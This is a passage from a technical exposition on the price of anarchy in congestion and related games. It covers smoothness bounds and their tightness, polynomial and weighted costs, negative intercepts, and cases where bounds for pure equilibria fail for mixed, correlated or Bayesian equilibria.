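where $G$ ranges over the games in the class that have a pure equilibrium, and $(\lambda, \mu)$ over the pairs that work for every game in the class. The left-hand side cannot exceed the right, because every smoothness bound is valid for pure equilibria. If the two sides are equal, no other method of proof can give a better bound for the pure equilibria of the class. The worst cases for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria lie between the two sides, so all four kinds of equilibrium then have the same worst-case ratio.

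Affine congestion games are tight, since the pair $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$ gives a bound of 5/2 and a three-player game attains it. More generally, Roughgarden's theorem shows that for every set $\mathcal{C}$ of nonnegative, nondecreasing cost functions, the congestion games with costs from $\mathcal{C}$ form a tight class. The theorem holds even if the worst ratio has no known formula or is infinite. Valid utility games with nondecreasing welfare are also tight.

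### One inequality per resource

Smoothness imposes a condition on every pair of outcomes of every game in the class. In congestion games we can replace all of these with a condition on single resources, because costs add up over resources. Suppose a resource with cost function $c$ has $x$ users in the outcome $s$ and $x^*$ users in $s^*$. We require

$$c(x+1)\,x^* \le \lambda\, c(x^*)\,x^* + \mu\, c(x)\,x$$

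for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$, every whole number $x \ge 0$ and every whole number $x^* \ge 1$.

As in the affine proof, the left-hand side covers the $x^*$ players whose deviations include this resource, and summing over all resources gives the smoothness inequality.

Resources that nobody uses in $s^*$ add nothing to the left-hand side but add $\mu c(x)x$ to the right, so we also need $\mu \ge 0$. If all costs are positive, this follows from the resource inequality, because with $x^* = 1$ and a negative $\mu$, the right-hand side would become negative for large $x$ while the left-hand side stays positive.

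Finding the best smoothness bound now involves only two unknowns, $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Each choice of $c$, $x$ and $x^*$ gives one linear inequality in them, which rules out the pairs on one side of a line. The remaining pairs form a region with straight edges, and the best bound is the lowest value of $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ in that region.

### The best pair when each resource costs $x$

Let $c(x) = x$, and consider only loads of up to 2. There are six inequalities.

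| $x$ | $x^*$ | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $\lambda \ge 1$ |
| 1 | 1 | $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$ |
| 2 | 1 | $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$ |
| 0 | 2 | $4\lambda \ge 2$ |
| 1 | 2 | $4\lambda + \mu \ge 4$ |
| 2 | 2 | $4\lambda + 4\mu \ge 6$ |

The three with $x^* = 2$ follow from the others, so we can drop them. Lowering either $\lambda$ or $\mu$ improves the bound, so the best pair must lie on the edge of the region.

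At $\mu = 0$, the third inequality requires $\lambda = 3$ and the bound is 3. As $\mu$ increases along the line $\lambda + 4\mu = 3$, the bound falls to $\tfrac52$ at $\mu = \tfrac13$. The edge then follows the line $\lambda + \mu = 2$, and the bound rises again, to 3 at $\mu = \tfrac12$. The best pair is therefore $(\lambda, \mu) = (\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$, where the two lines meet. Larger loads add more inequalities, but this pair satisfies them all, by the integer inequality from the proof of the 5/2 bound.

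We can also see directly that no other pair does better. Averaging $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$ and $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$ gives

$$\lambda + \tfrac52\mu \ge \tfrac52,$$

which rearranges to $\lambda/(1-\mu) \ge \tfrac52$.

### How the two inequalities dictate a bad game

We can use the same average to build a game with a pure equilibrium that costs 5/2 times the optimum. Arrange some resources in a circle, with one player for each resource. Each player uses $x$ consecutive resources in the bad outcome and $x^*$ consecutive resources from the rest of the circle in the optimum. If each player starts one place further round than the last, every resource has $x$ users in the bad outcome and $x^*$ in the optimum. Each player's cost is then $c(x)x$ in the bad outcome, $c(x+1)x^*$ after switching alone to its strategy from the optimum, and $c(x^*)x^*$ in the optimum. These are the three quantities in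 the resource inequality.

With $c(x) = x$, neither of the two binding inequalities produces a bad equilibrium by itself. When $x = x^* = 1$, staying costs 1 and switching costs 2, so the players stay, but the outcome is no worse than the optimum. When $x = 2$ and $x^* = 1$, staying costs 4, which is four times the optimum, but switching costs only 3, so the players switch.

If every strategy now covers both circles and all costs are halved, staying and switching each cost a player $\tfrac52$, so the bad outcome is an equilibrium. In the optimum, each player's cost is 1. With three resources on each circle, this is the three-player game that attains 5/2.

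The general construction gives the circles weights $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, chosen so that staying and switching cost the same amount $A$. Let $B$ be a player's cost in the optimum. Mixing the two resource inequalities with these weights gives $A \le \lambda B + \mu A$, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} \ge \frac{A}{B}.$$

Both inequalities hold with equality at the corner, so the best smoothness bound is exactly the ratio $A/B$ of the game. Roughgarden shows that this works whenever there are finitely many positive cost functions, the loads have an upper limit and some pair attains the best bound. Limiting arguments extend the theorem to any set of cost functions. Van den Bosse and colleagues used the same duality to get exact results for two players. They computed worst-case games with a linear programme and used its dual to prove that no game is worse.

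A single circle is enough when costs grow so fast that no pair attains the best bound for limited loads. Each of $n+1$ players owns a resource that costs each user $x!$ when $x$ players use it, and each player can use either its own resource or all $n$ of the others. If everyone uses the others' resources, each resource has $n$ users and each player's cost is $n \cdot n!$. This is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would have a higher cost of $(n+1)!$. In the optimum, each player uses its own resource at a cost of 1. The ratio is therefore $n \cdot n!$, which is 4 with three players, 18 with four and 96 with five, and has no upper limit. *The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games* (2013) concerns costs of this kind, which grow faster than any polynomial.

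### Polynomial costs and players with different weights

With quadratic costs, the same method gives a much higher ratio. For $c(x) = x^2$, the binding inequalities are $\lambda + 8\mu \ge 9$ and $\lambda + 27\mu \ge 16$, which come from $x = 2$ and $x = 3$ respectively, both with $x^* = 1$. Staying and switching cost the same if one circle has 11 times the weight of the other. The game needs four players and four resources on each circle.

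| | Cost per user | Users in bad outcome | Player's cost if it stays | If it switches alone | In the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier circle | $11x^2$ | 2 | 88 | 99 | 11 |
| Lighter circle | $x^2$ | 3 | 27 | 16 | 1 |
| Both | | | 115 | 115 | 12 |

The price of anarchy is therefore $115/12 \approx 9.58$. This is also the exact value for all quadratic cost functions with nonnegative coefficients.

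Aland, Dumrauf and colleagues (2006), in *Exact Price of Anarchy for Polynomial Congestion Games*, found the exact values for polynomials of every degree, before the general theorem existed. Gairing (2014), in *Quantifying the Efficiency of Congestion Games*, gives the formulas in terms of $\Phi_d$, the positive solution of $(\Phi_d + 1)^d = \Phi_d^{\,d+1}$.

| Highest degree $d$ | $\Phi_d$ | Players of equal weight | Players of any weight |
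|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.618 | 2.5 | 2.618 |
| 2 | 2.148 | 9.583 | 9.909 |
| 3 | 2.630 | 41.54 | 47.82 |

The last column is $\Phi_d^{\,d+1}$, and the resource inequality explains why. When players have different weights, $x$ and $x^*$ are total weights, which need not be whole numbers, and a player who joins a resource can add any amount. The inequality becomes

$$c(x+x^*)\,x^* \le \lambda\, c(x^*)\,x^* + \mu\, c(x)\,x.$$

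For $c(x) = x^d$ and $x^* = 1$, the left-hand side is $(x+1)^d$ and the coefficient of $\mu$ is $x^{d+1}$. These are equal at $x = \Phi_d$, so that load alone makes the bound at least $\Phi_d^{\,d+1}$. With equal weights, loads must be whole numbers, so the worst game mixes the whole numbers on either side of $\Phi_d$, which gives a slightly lower ratio.

These ratios don't depend on the number of players or the size of the network, but they rise quickly with the degree. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) gives the growth rate as $\Theta(d/\log d)^d$, with or without weights. A guarantee of 41.54 times the optimum for every coarse correlated equilibrium is of little practical use. Tightness means only that no better bound can be proved for the class as a whole.

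Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden (2010) proved in *Weighted Congestion Games* that weighted congestion games are tight too. Gairing explains that this requires a mild assumption, namely that if $c(x)$ is an allowed cost function, then so are $r\,c(x)$ and $c(rx)$ for every positive $r$. Polynomials with nonnegative coefficients satisfy it.

Giving all players the same strategies does not improve the worst case in general congestion games. Bhawalkar and colleagues proved this but left open whether it also holds when strategies are routes through a network, according to *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games* (Hao and Michini, 2023). Hao and Michini show that, for polynomial costs, the worst ratio in symmetric network games is very close to that in asymmetric ones.

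Pure and coarse correlated equilibria can have the same worst case even where smoothness does not apply. *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* proves this for a wider class of weighted games, using linear-programming duality. The result covers costs that fall as more players join, as when users split a fixed charge, and objectives such as the highest individual cost. It also holds for approximate equilibria.

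### A continuum of players

When traffic is a continuum of negligibly small drivers, a driver who switches roads leaves the load unchanged, so the resource inequality loses its "+1":

$$c(x)\,x^* \le \lambda\, c(x^*)\,x^* + \mu\, c(x)\,x,$$

where $x$ and $x^*$ can be any nonnegative real numbers. The pair $(1, \tfrac14)$, which gave 4/3 for roads with cost $x$, is also the best for affine costs in general.

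An example from Gairing, with 100 cars treated as a continuous flow, shows that the bound of 4/3 is exact. One road takes $x$ minutes when $x$ cars use it, and the other always takes 100 minutes. In equilibrium every car takes the first road, so the total is $100 \cdot 100 = 10{,}000$ minutes. If half the cars took the other road, the total would be $50 \cdot 50 + 50 \cdot 100 = 7{,}500$ minutes. Roughgarden notes that, under modest assumptions, two parallel roads are always enough to produce the worst case in this model, whereas games with finitely many players generally need two circles.

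An extension theorem is unnecessary for these games because all their coarse correlated equilibria have the same cost. Roughgarden attributes this result to earlier work by Blum and others. To see why it holds, let $\hat f_e$ be the load on road $e$ in a pure equilibrium, and let $f_e$ be the random load in a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Each driver could ignore the mediator and always take the route it uses in the pure equilibrium. Since no driver gains by doing so,

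$$\mathbb{E}\sum_e c_e(f_e)\,f_e \le \mathbb{E}\sum_e c_e(f_e)\,\hat f_e.$$

In the pure equilibrium everyone already takes a fastest route, so at those travel times no other way of routing the traffic has a lower total:

$$\sum_e c_e(\hat f_e)\,\hat f_e \le \sum_e c_e(\hat f_e)\,f_e \quad \text{for every possible } f.$$

Averaging this over $f$ and adding it to the previous inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_e \big(c_e(f_e) - c_e(\hat f_e)\big)\big(f_e - \hat f_e\big) \le 0.$$

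But no term in this sum can be negative, because costs do not fall as loads rise. Every term must therefore be zero, so with probability 1 each road has the same travel time as in the pure equilibrium. Given these travel times, the two inequalities imply that the expected total cost equals that of the pure equilibrium.

For example, suppose that one unit of traffic can use either of two roads, each with cost $x$ when it carries $x$ units of traffic, and a mediator sends all of the traffic down one road chosen at random. Every driver's cost is 1. A driver who always takes road A finds it full half of the time and empty otherwise, so their average cost is $\tfrac12$. The drivers would therefore opt out of the mediator's plan. In the pure equilibrium, where the traffic splits evenly, everyone's cost is also $\tfrac12$.

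### The worst game and any other game

Tightness describes the worst game in a class. If a pure equilibrium of a game attains the class bound, all four ratios are the same, because the ratios for the larger sets of equilibria cannot exceed the bound either. In other games the ratios can differ. In the two-link game, the ratio is 1 for pure equilibria and 3/2 for the other three kinds. Roughgarden cites other games in which all four kinds of equilibrium have different worst-case costs.

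If all we know about a game is that its costs are affine, assuming that the players reach a pure equilibrium does not give a better guarantee. The assumption may give a much better one for a particular game, or for a narrower class that excludes the games attaining the bound. For example, symmetric games on parallel links with affine costs are not a tight class.

### When the cost function has a negative intercept

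The 5/2 bound requires affine costs $c(x) = ax + b$ to have $b \ge 0$. Without this condition it can fail badly, as the two-link game with 0.99 subtracted from each cost showed. Piliouras and colleagues object that the condition excludes realistic costs. Suppose a machine takes 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it must cool down between tasks. The total time for $x$ tasks is $2x - 1$ seconds, which is positive and increasing for every load that can occur but has an intercept of $-1$.

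We can see the effect of such costs by setting $x = x^* = 1$ in the resource inequality:

$$c(2) \le (\lambda + \mu)\,c(1).$$

Let $R = c(2)/c(1)$, so that $\lambda \ge R - \mu$. Since $R \ge 1$ and $0 \le \mu < 1$,

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} \ge \frac{R-\mu}{1-\mu} \ge R.$$

No smoothness bound for the class can therefore be below $R$. If negative intercepts are allowed, $c(1)$ can be arbitrarily close to 0 while $c(2)$ stays at 1, so $R$ is unbounded and no finite smoothness bound exists. Roughgarden's theorem still applies because it requires costs to be nonnegative and nondecreasing but does not restrict their coefficients, so pure equilibria can be arbitrarily bad too.

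A variant of the three-player game confirms this. Every resource has the affine cost with $c(1) = \delta$, $c(2) = 1$ and $c(3) = 2 - \delta$, where $0 < \delta \le \tfrac12$. If all three players use their long strategies, each has a cost of $2 + \delta$. A player who switched alone to the short strategy would have a cost of $3 - \delta$, which is no lower, so this is an equilibrium. In the optimum each player's cost is $2\delta$. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is $\tfrac52$ at $\delta = \tfrac12$, where the intercept is zero, but 100.5 at $\delta = 0.01$.

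Piliouras and colleagues use two games in their proof. One has two links, with $c(1) = \varepsilon^2$ and $c(2) = \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon < \tfrac12$. If both players choose a link by coin toss, the ratio is $(1+\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, even though the cost functions become almost flat. The other game has four resources and two pure equilibria, one of which costs $w$ times as much as the other, for any $w > 1$.

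They conclude that whether the price of anarchy is bounded depends on how we write the cost function and not on how players behave. They are right that the ratio can change while the incentives stay the same. But for affine costs $c(x) = ax + b$, the condition $b \ge 0$ also holds exactly when a second user at most doubles the cost, since $c(2) \le 2c(1)$ is the same as $2a + b \le 2a + 2b$. If a resource is almost free for one user and expensive for two, sharing it really does multiply the cost.

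A negative intercept does not by itself make the bound infinite. If we require $c(2) \le R\,c(1)$ for some fixed $R \ge 2$, the binding inequalities again come from $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ with $x^* = 1$. They are $\lambda + \mu \ge R$ and $\lambda + 2R\mu \ge 2R - 1$, and the corner where they meet gives an exact bound of

$$2R - 2 + \frac1R.$$

This is 5/2 for $R = 2$. For the machine with a cool-down period, $R = 3$ and the bound is $13/3$, or about 4.33. It holds for both pure and coarse correlated equilibria, so the extension theorem still does not weaken the bound here. Anyone who fits an affine curve to data can estimate $R$ and use this bound in place of 5/2.

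A very high ratio also does not always mean a large loss. In the two-link game with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the players' combined expected cost in the coin-tossing equilibrium is 50.5 times the optimum but only 0.0099 above it.

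## When does a bound for pure equilibria fail for mixed or correlated ones?

A bound for pure equilibria can fail for other kinds of equilibria when its proof uses something specific to pure ones, such as an extra inequality or a deviation that a player can plan only by knowing what the others do. It can also fail because the objective is not a sum, or because players have private information.

### Parallel links

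If all players choose one link from the same set and every link has an affine cost, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 4/3. A game with two players attains this ratio. Let link A cost each of its users $x$ when $x$ players use it, and let link B always cost 2. If both players take A, each has a cost of 2 and gains nothing by moving to B. The total cost is 4, but it would be 3 if one of them moved.

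Mixed equilibria can be worse than pure ones, as in the two-link game, where the ratio is 3/2. If $n$ players each choose uniformly at random among $n$ links of cost $x$, each player shares a link with $(n-1)/n$ others on average. The expected cost per player is then $2 - 1/n$, while the optimum is 1, so the ratio approaches 2 as $n$ grows. Roughgarden concludes that no smoothness argument can prove the bound 4/3, because a bound proved that way would also hold for mixed equilibria.

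Fotakis, in *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths*, gives a proof that shows where the better bound comes from. Let $x_e$ be the number of players on link $e$ in a pure equilibrium and $x^*_e$ the number in the optimum. Some links have more players than in the optimum and others have fewer, and the surpluses and shortages add up to the same number. We can therefore pair each surplus player with a vacancy. In equilibrium the player's cost is at most what it would be in that vacancy, so

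$$\sum_{e:\,x_e > x^*_e} (x_e - x^*_e)\,c_e(x_e) \;\le \sum_{e:\,x_e < x^*_e} (x^*_e - x_e)\,c_e(x_e+1).$$

The rest of the proof treats the two kinds of link separately. On a link with a surplus, affine costs satisfy

$$x_e\,c_e(x_e) \le x^*_e\,c_e(x^*_e) + \tfrac14 x_e\,c_e(x_e) + (x_e - x^*_e)\,c_e(x_e).$$

On a link with a shortage, costs do not fall as the load rises and loads are whole numbers, so

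$$x_e\,c_e(x_e) \le x^*_e\,c_e(x^*_e) - (x^*_e - x_e)\,c_e(x_e+1).$$

We add these up over all links. By the pairing inequality, the last terms total at most zero, so $C(s) \le C(s^*) + \tfrac14 C(s)$, which rearranges to $C(s) \le \tfrac43 C(s^*)$.

The pairing inequality holds at pure equilibria but not at every outcome. In the two-link game, the inequality's left-hand side is 2 and its right-hand side is 1 when both players choose the same link. If each player picks a link by tossing a coin, they choose the same one half of the time, so the inequality also fails on average.

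Another proof uses the potential $\Phi$. On parallel links, every pure equilibrium has the lowest possible potential. Moving from a pure equilibrium to any other outcome removes some terms from the sum that defines $\Phi$ and adds the same number elsewhere. Each term removed from link $e$ is at most $c_e(x_e)$, and each term added on link $e'$ is at least $c_{e'}(x_{e'}+1)$. At equilibrium $c_e(x_e) \le c_{e'}(x_{e'}+1)$, so $\Phi$ cannot fall. A mixed equilibrium need not minimize the expected potential. In the two-link game, $\Phi$ is 2 when the players use different links and 3 when they share one, so the coin-tossing equilibrium has an expected potential of 2.5.

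These properties also depend on the shape of the network. Fotakis extends the 4/3 bound to certain networks in which every route includes a road that no other route uses, but shows that it fails on a slightly more complex network. In that network, three pairs of parallel roads, each road with cost $x$, lie one after another between the start and the destination, and a separate direct road costs $5x$. In the optimum, one of three players takes the direct road and the other two never share a road, for a total of $5 + 3 + 3 = 11$.

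In a bad pure equilibrium, all three players avoid the direct road. Each pair of roads then has one road with two users and one with a single user, and each player is alone on exactly one road. Each player's cost is $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$, for a total of 15 and a ratio of $15/11 \approx 1.36$. The three crowded roads together form a route that costs 6, more than the direct road, but no player uses all three, so none has a reason to switch.

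### Deviations that could disconnect a network

Smoothness arguments fail in network formation games when a player who switches alone to its links in the optimal network can disconnect the network. A game with three players shows how much the bounds for pure and correlated equilibria can then differ. Each player chooses which of the others to link to and pays 10 for each link it chooses. A link exists if at least one of the two players it joins pays for it. A player's cost is what it pays plus its distances, in links, to the other two players, and is infinite if it cannot reach one of them.

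The cheapest network is a path of two links, each paid for by one player. The links cost 20 and the distances add up to 8, so the optimum is 28. Every pure equilibrium is also such a path. No player is cut off, because anyone can link to both others for a total cost of 22. No player pays for a redundant link, because dropping it saves 10 and lengthens the player's distances by at most 1. The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is therefore 1.

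No smoothness argument in which players deviate to their strategies in an optimum can prove this or any other finite bound. An optimum has only two links, so at least one of the three players pays for no links. Suppose this is player 1, and let $s$ be the outcome in which player 1 pays for both links and the others pay for none. Both outcomes cost 28. But if player 1 alone switches from $s$ to its strategy in the optimum, no links remain and its cost is infinite.

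The proof for pure equilibria avoids the problem by having each player drop only links the network doesn't need. Which links are unnecessary depends on what the other players have bought, and a mediator can exploit this. Suppose the mediator almost always tells all three players to pay for both of their links. On rare occasions, it picks one player at random to pay for both and tells the others to pay for nothing.

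A player told "both" might be the only one paying for links, in which case dropping one would make the player's cost infinite. The player therefore obeys, however small that chance is. A player told "nothing" knows that somebody else is connecting everyone, so an extra link would cost 10 and save only a distance of 1. Since no player gains by disobeying, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. The mediator can make the expected cost arbitrarily close to 66, which is about 2.36 times the optimum.

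The total cost cannot exceed 66, because each player could always commit to both links at a cost of 22. This deviation is fixed, so the weaker bound also holds for coarse correlated equilibria. The example depends on the infinite penalty. If being cut off had a large but finite cost, the mediator would have to make a player the only payer often enough that dropping a link would not lower that player's expected cost.

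### The load on the fullest link

The price of anarchy was first studied for the load on the fullest link, which is a maximum rather than a sum. This objective is often called the makespan because in scheduling it is the time when the last machine finishes. According to Roughgarden, researchers immediately recognised that the worst-case ratio for the makespan depends on the kind of equilibrium.

For pure equilibria on $m$ identical links, the ratio is at most $2m/(m+1)$, even if players have different loads. Let $L$ be the load on the fullest link. If only one player uses it, no outcome has a lower makespan. Otherwise the lightest player there has a load of at most $L/2$, and every other link must carry at least $L/2$, or this player would move. The total load is then at least $(m+1)L/2$, and the optimum is at least the average load per link, which gives the bound.

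With two links, the bound for pure equilibria is 4/3. Players with loads 2, 2, 1 and 1 reach it if the two heavy players share a link, because that link then has load 4, while an even split would give each link load 3. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's ratio for mixed equilibria on two links is 3/2, so the pure bound already fails in this case.

The gap widens as the number of links grows. Suppose 91 players, each with a load of 1, choose among 91 links. In a pure equilibrium, each player has their own link and the makespan is 1. If the players choose uniformly at random, which is a mixed equilibrium, the fullest link has about 4.2 users on average.

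A mediator can do much worse. It sends ten random players to one random link and each of the other 81 to a random link of its own. A player told to use a link has a probability of $10/91$ of sharing it with nine others, so it expects to meet $90/91$ other players there. On average, the remaining players are spread evenly over the other 90 links, so the player would also expect to meet $90/91$ others on any of those. Switching links therefore does not help, so the advice is a correlated equilibrium, and its makespan is always 10.

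No coarse correlated equilibrium has an expected makespan above 10. Every player has some fixed link on which it would meet at most $90/91$ others on average, so in equilibrium its expected cost is at most $1 + 90/91$, and the players' expected costs add up to at most $91 + 90 = 181$. The total cost is $\sum_e x_e^2$, and $\sum_e x_e$ is always 91, so the expected value of $\sum_e x_e(x_e-1)$ is at most 90. If the fullest link has $M$ users, it contributes $M(M-1)$ to this sum, so the expected value of $M$ is at most 10. The same argument works for $k(k-1)+1$ players on as many links, where the worst makespan is $k$.

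| Players and links | Pure equilibria | Uniform random choice | Worst correlated or coarse correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | about 3.3 | 5 |
| 91 | 1 | about 4.2 | 10 |
| 9,901 | 1 | about 6.7 | 100 |

With $n$ players, the third column grows as $\ln n / \ln\ln n$ and the last as $\sqrt{n}$. The last column also applies to players who learn over time with no external regret, because their long-run play forms a coarse correlated equilibrium.

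The total cost does not show this difference. With 91 players, it is 181 on average under uniform random choice and $10^2 + 81 = 181$ under the mediator's scheme. An equilibrium condition limits each player's average cost, and the average total cost is the sum of these averages. The makespan depends instead on the highest cost in each draw. Under the mediator's scheme, every player expects a cost just below 2, but ten of them always have a cost of 10.

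### Products of payoffs

Averaging also complicates bounds on Nash welfare, the weighted product of the players' payoffs, because the expected product can differ from the product of the expected payoffs. This is why the multiplicative smoothness bound of Shilov and colleagues extends to coarse correlated equilibria only when the exponent $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose a lottery gives two players payoffs of 4 and 1 or 1 and 4, each with probability 1/2. The product is always 4, so its expected value is 4. But each player expects 2.5, and the product of these expectations is 6.25. Shilov and colleagues evaluate a lottery by the players' expected payoffs because players compare these when deciding whether to deviate.

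With $\lambda = 1$ this choice works. Let $\bar W$ be the product of the players' expected payoffs, raised to the weights $p_i$. The equilibrium condition and a standard inequality for averages of products (Hölder's inequality) give

$$\bar W \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})\big]^{p_i} \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i \pi_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})^{p_i}\Big] \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\,W(s^*).$$

The lottery shows why the welfare terms do not cancel when $\lambda$ is smaller. With weights of 1/2, the welfare is 2 in each outcome but 2.5 at the expected payoffs. The proof therefore fails, but the bound may still hold.

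The special case still covers games in which players with different weights each choose one resource, whose payoff falls as the total weight on it rises, at worst like $1/x^p$. If each player moves alone to the resource it uses in another outcome, its weight adds to the weight already there. In the worst case for the product, this doubles the weight on every resource that the players move to, which divides payoffs by $2^p$. The condition therefore holds with $\Lambda = 2^p$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the bound of $2^p$ applies to both pure and coarse correlated equilibria.

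The argument for using a product rather than a sum is that a sum depends on the units of each player's payoffs, as the following prisoner's dilemma shows. Its ratios match those of a two-player example from Shilov and colleagues.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both players defect in the only equilibrium. Total welfare is 4 there and 6 if both cooperate, a ratio of 3/2. If we multiply the row player's payoffs by 3, its preferences stay the same, but the equilibrium total becomes 8. The optimal outcome is now for the row player to defect while the other cooperates, which gives a total of 13 and a ratio of 13/8. If we measure welfare by the product of the players' payoffs instead, the ratio is 9/4 in both versions.

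This objection is strong when payoffs represent satisfaction but weak when they share a natural unit, such as minutes of travel in a traffic game. A planner who wants to minimise total travel time has no reason to rescale one driver's minutes. Using the product of payoffs would also make doubling one driver's payoff equally valuable however small that payoff was.

### Players with private information

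A driver usually knows their own destination but not everyone else's. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) models this by giving each player $i$ a private type $t_i$, such as a destination or a willingness to pay. The players know the joint distribution of the types. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy minimises that player's expected cost, given their own type and the other players' strategies, which can depend on those players' types.

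The optimal outcome $c^*(t)$ now depends on the whole list of types $t$. Smoothness requires

$$\sum_i C_i\big(t_i;\, c^*_i(t), a_{-i}\big) \le \lambda\, C\big(t;\, c^*(t)\big) + \mu\, C(r;\, a)$$

for any two lists of types $t$ and $r$ and any outcome $a$ that is possible under $r$. The deviations thus come from one list of types and the current outcome from another. Affine congestion games satisfy this with the usual pair $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$, because the original proof counts the users of each road and does not ask where they are going.

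A player cannot deviate to $c^*_i(t)$ because it does not know the other players' types. It can instead sample types for the others from the known distribution and play its part in the outcome that is optimal for its own type and the sampled ones. If types are independent, its own type and the sampled ones together are distributed like a fresh draw of all players' types, independent of the opponents' real types. The smoothness inequality then applies on average, and the proof continues as before. With independent types, Roughgarden thus extends the bound of 5/2 to drivers with private origins and destinations, and the bound of about 2.618 to players with private weights.

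If types are correlated, the 5/2 bound can fail badly. In an example from Roughgarden, here with 100 players, there are 110 roads of cost $x$. Ten are chosen at random to be shared, and each player is randomly assigned one of the others as its private road. Each player must use one road from a list of the ten shared roads and its private one, but the list does not show which road is private.

If everyone used their private road, the total cost would be 100, or 1 per player. But players cannot tell the eleven roads apart, so everyone picking at random is an equilibrium. Each shared road then attracts $99/11 = 9$ of the other players on average and costs a player 10, while the private road costs 1. The average cost per player is $(10 \cdot 10 + 1)/11 \approx 9.2$, about 9.2 times what it would be if everyone used their private road. With $n$ players, this ratio grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

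Any two players could find the ten shared roads by comparing their lists. A player who sees only its own list has to guess the others in a way that is consistent with it, and each of its eleven roads is equally likely to be the private one. The deviation that works for independent types therefore amounts to picking a road at random, which the player already does.

A smoothness bound still holds when types are correlated if each player's action in an optimal outcome depends only on its own type. This condition holds in an auction that search engines use to sell advertising slots, where higher bidders get better slots and each pays the next-highest bid per click. If every bidder bids half its own value, bidders with higher values always get better slots, which maximizes welfare. These auctions are $(\tfrac12, 1)$-smooth as long as nobody bids above their value, so every Bayes–Nash equilibrium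 has at least a quarter of the maximum expected welfare, even if values are correlated. Roughgarden credits this argument to Lucier and Paes Leme and reports that later work raised the guarantee to 0.342.

In simultaneous second-price auctions, by contrast, the goods a bidder receives in the optimal allocation depend on the other bidders' valuations. The guarantee of half the maximum welfare still holds when valuations are independent, but when they are correlated, it weakens as the number of goods grows.

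A mediator can also advise players in games with private information. The resulting solutions are called Bayes correlated equilibria, and their several versions differ in what the mediator knows. Kaito Fujii's *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (2023) studies a mediator who asks players for their types before advising them. It extends smoothness bounds to equilibria that a suitable learning process reaches.

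In the game with 110 roads, such a mediator could compare the lists and tell each player which road is private. If the players follow this advice, each has a cost of 1, the lowest possible. The mediator could instead use the lists to send ten randomly chosen players to each of the ten shared roads, giving each player a cost of 10. Of the other ten roads on a player's list, nine have ten users and one is empty, but the player cannot tell which. A player who switched would therefore have an average cost of $(9 \cdot 11 + 1)/10 = 10$, so nobody gains by disobeying. The total cost is 1,000 and the ratio is 10, slightly worse than when the players choose at random.

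### The harm and good a mediator can do in one game

The worst correlated equilibrium can have a much higher cost than the worst Nash equilibrium, even in very small games. *The Price of Mediation* (Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues, 2014) divides the first cost by the second, counting both pure and mixed Nash equilibria. This ratio measures how much an incompetent or self-interested mediator can raise the cost. In the crossing game it is 1, because the crash-prone advice has no higher cost than the mixed equilibrium.

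With two players, two strategies each and nonnegative costs, the ratio is always below 2 but can come arbitrarily close to 2. One game from a family whose ratios approach 2 has the following costs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 100, 1.8 |
| **Bottom** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The worst Nash equilibrium is Top–Left, at a cost of 1. The mixed equilibrium costs slightly less because it produces the disastrous outcome, Top–Right, less than once in a thousand times. A mediator can produce Top–Right about 0.75 per cent of the time without giving either player a reason to disobey. It does so by recommending Top–Left, Top–Right and Bottom–Right in the proportions 1,000 to 8 to 64, and the expected cost is about 1.69.

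With three strategies each, Bradonjić and colleagues find a game in which all of the damage comes from the mediator.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 2 | 5, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |

In this game, a bound for pure equilibria extends to mixed ones but not to correlated ones. The only Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is Top–Middle, with zero cost for every player. But the game also has a correlated equilibrium with an expected total cost of 3.6. It puts probability 3/5 on Centre–Left, 1/5 on Bottom–Left, 1/15 each on Top–Middle and Centre–Right, and 1/30 each on Bottom–Middle and Bottom–Right.

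The ratio is infinite here only because the Nash cost is zero. If we add 1 to every cost in the table, the equilibria stay the same, and their costs become 2 and 5.6. The ratio is then 2.8, still far above 1.

Bradonjić and colleagues also study load balancing, in which all players choose one resource from the same list. With linear costs, the worst correlated equilibrium is no worse than the worst Nash equilibrium. With concave costs, it can be worse by a factor of at most 4. With convex costs, the factor can grow exponentially with the number of players. In any affine congestion game, the factor is at most 5/2, because the bound for the class limits the cost of every correlated equilibrium to 5/2 times the optimum, and no Nash equilibrium has a cost below the optimum.

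A good mediator can also make players much better off than they would be in any Nash equilibrium. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, compare the best correlated equilibrium with the best Nash equilibrium in games with nonnegative payoffs. In a variant of Aumann's game of chicken, the best Nash equilibrium gives the players 6 in total, while a mediator can give them $20/3$. For two players with two strategies each, the improvement is at most a factor of $4/3$. If one player has a third strategy, or there is a third player, the improvement can be arbitrarily large.

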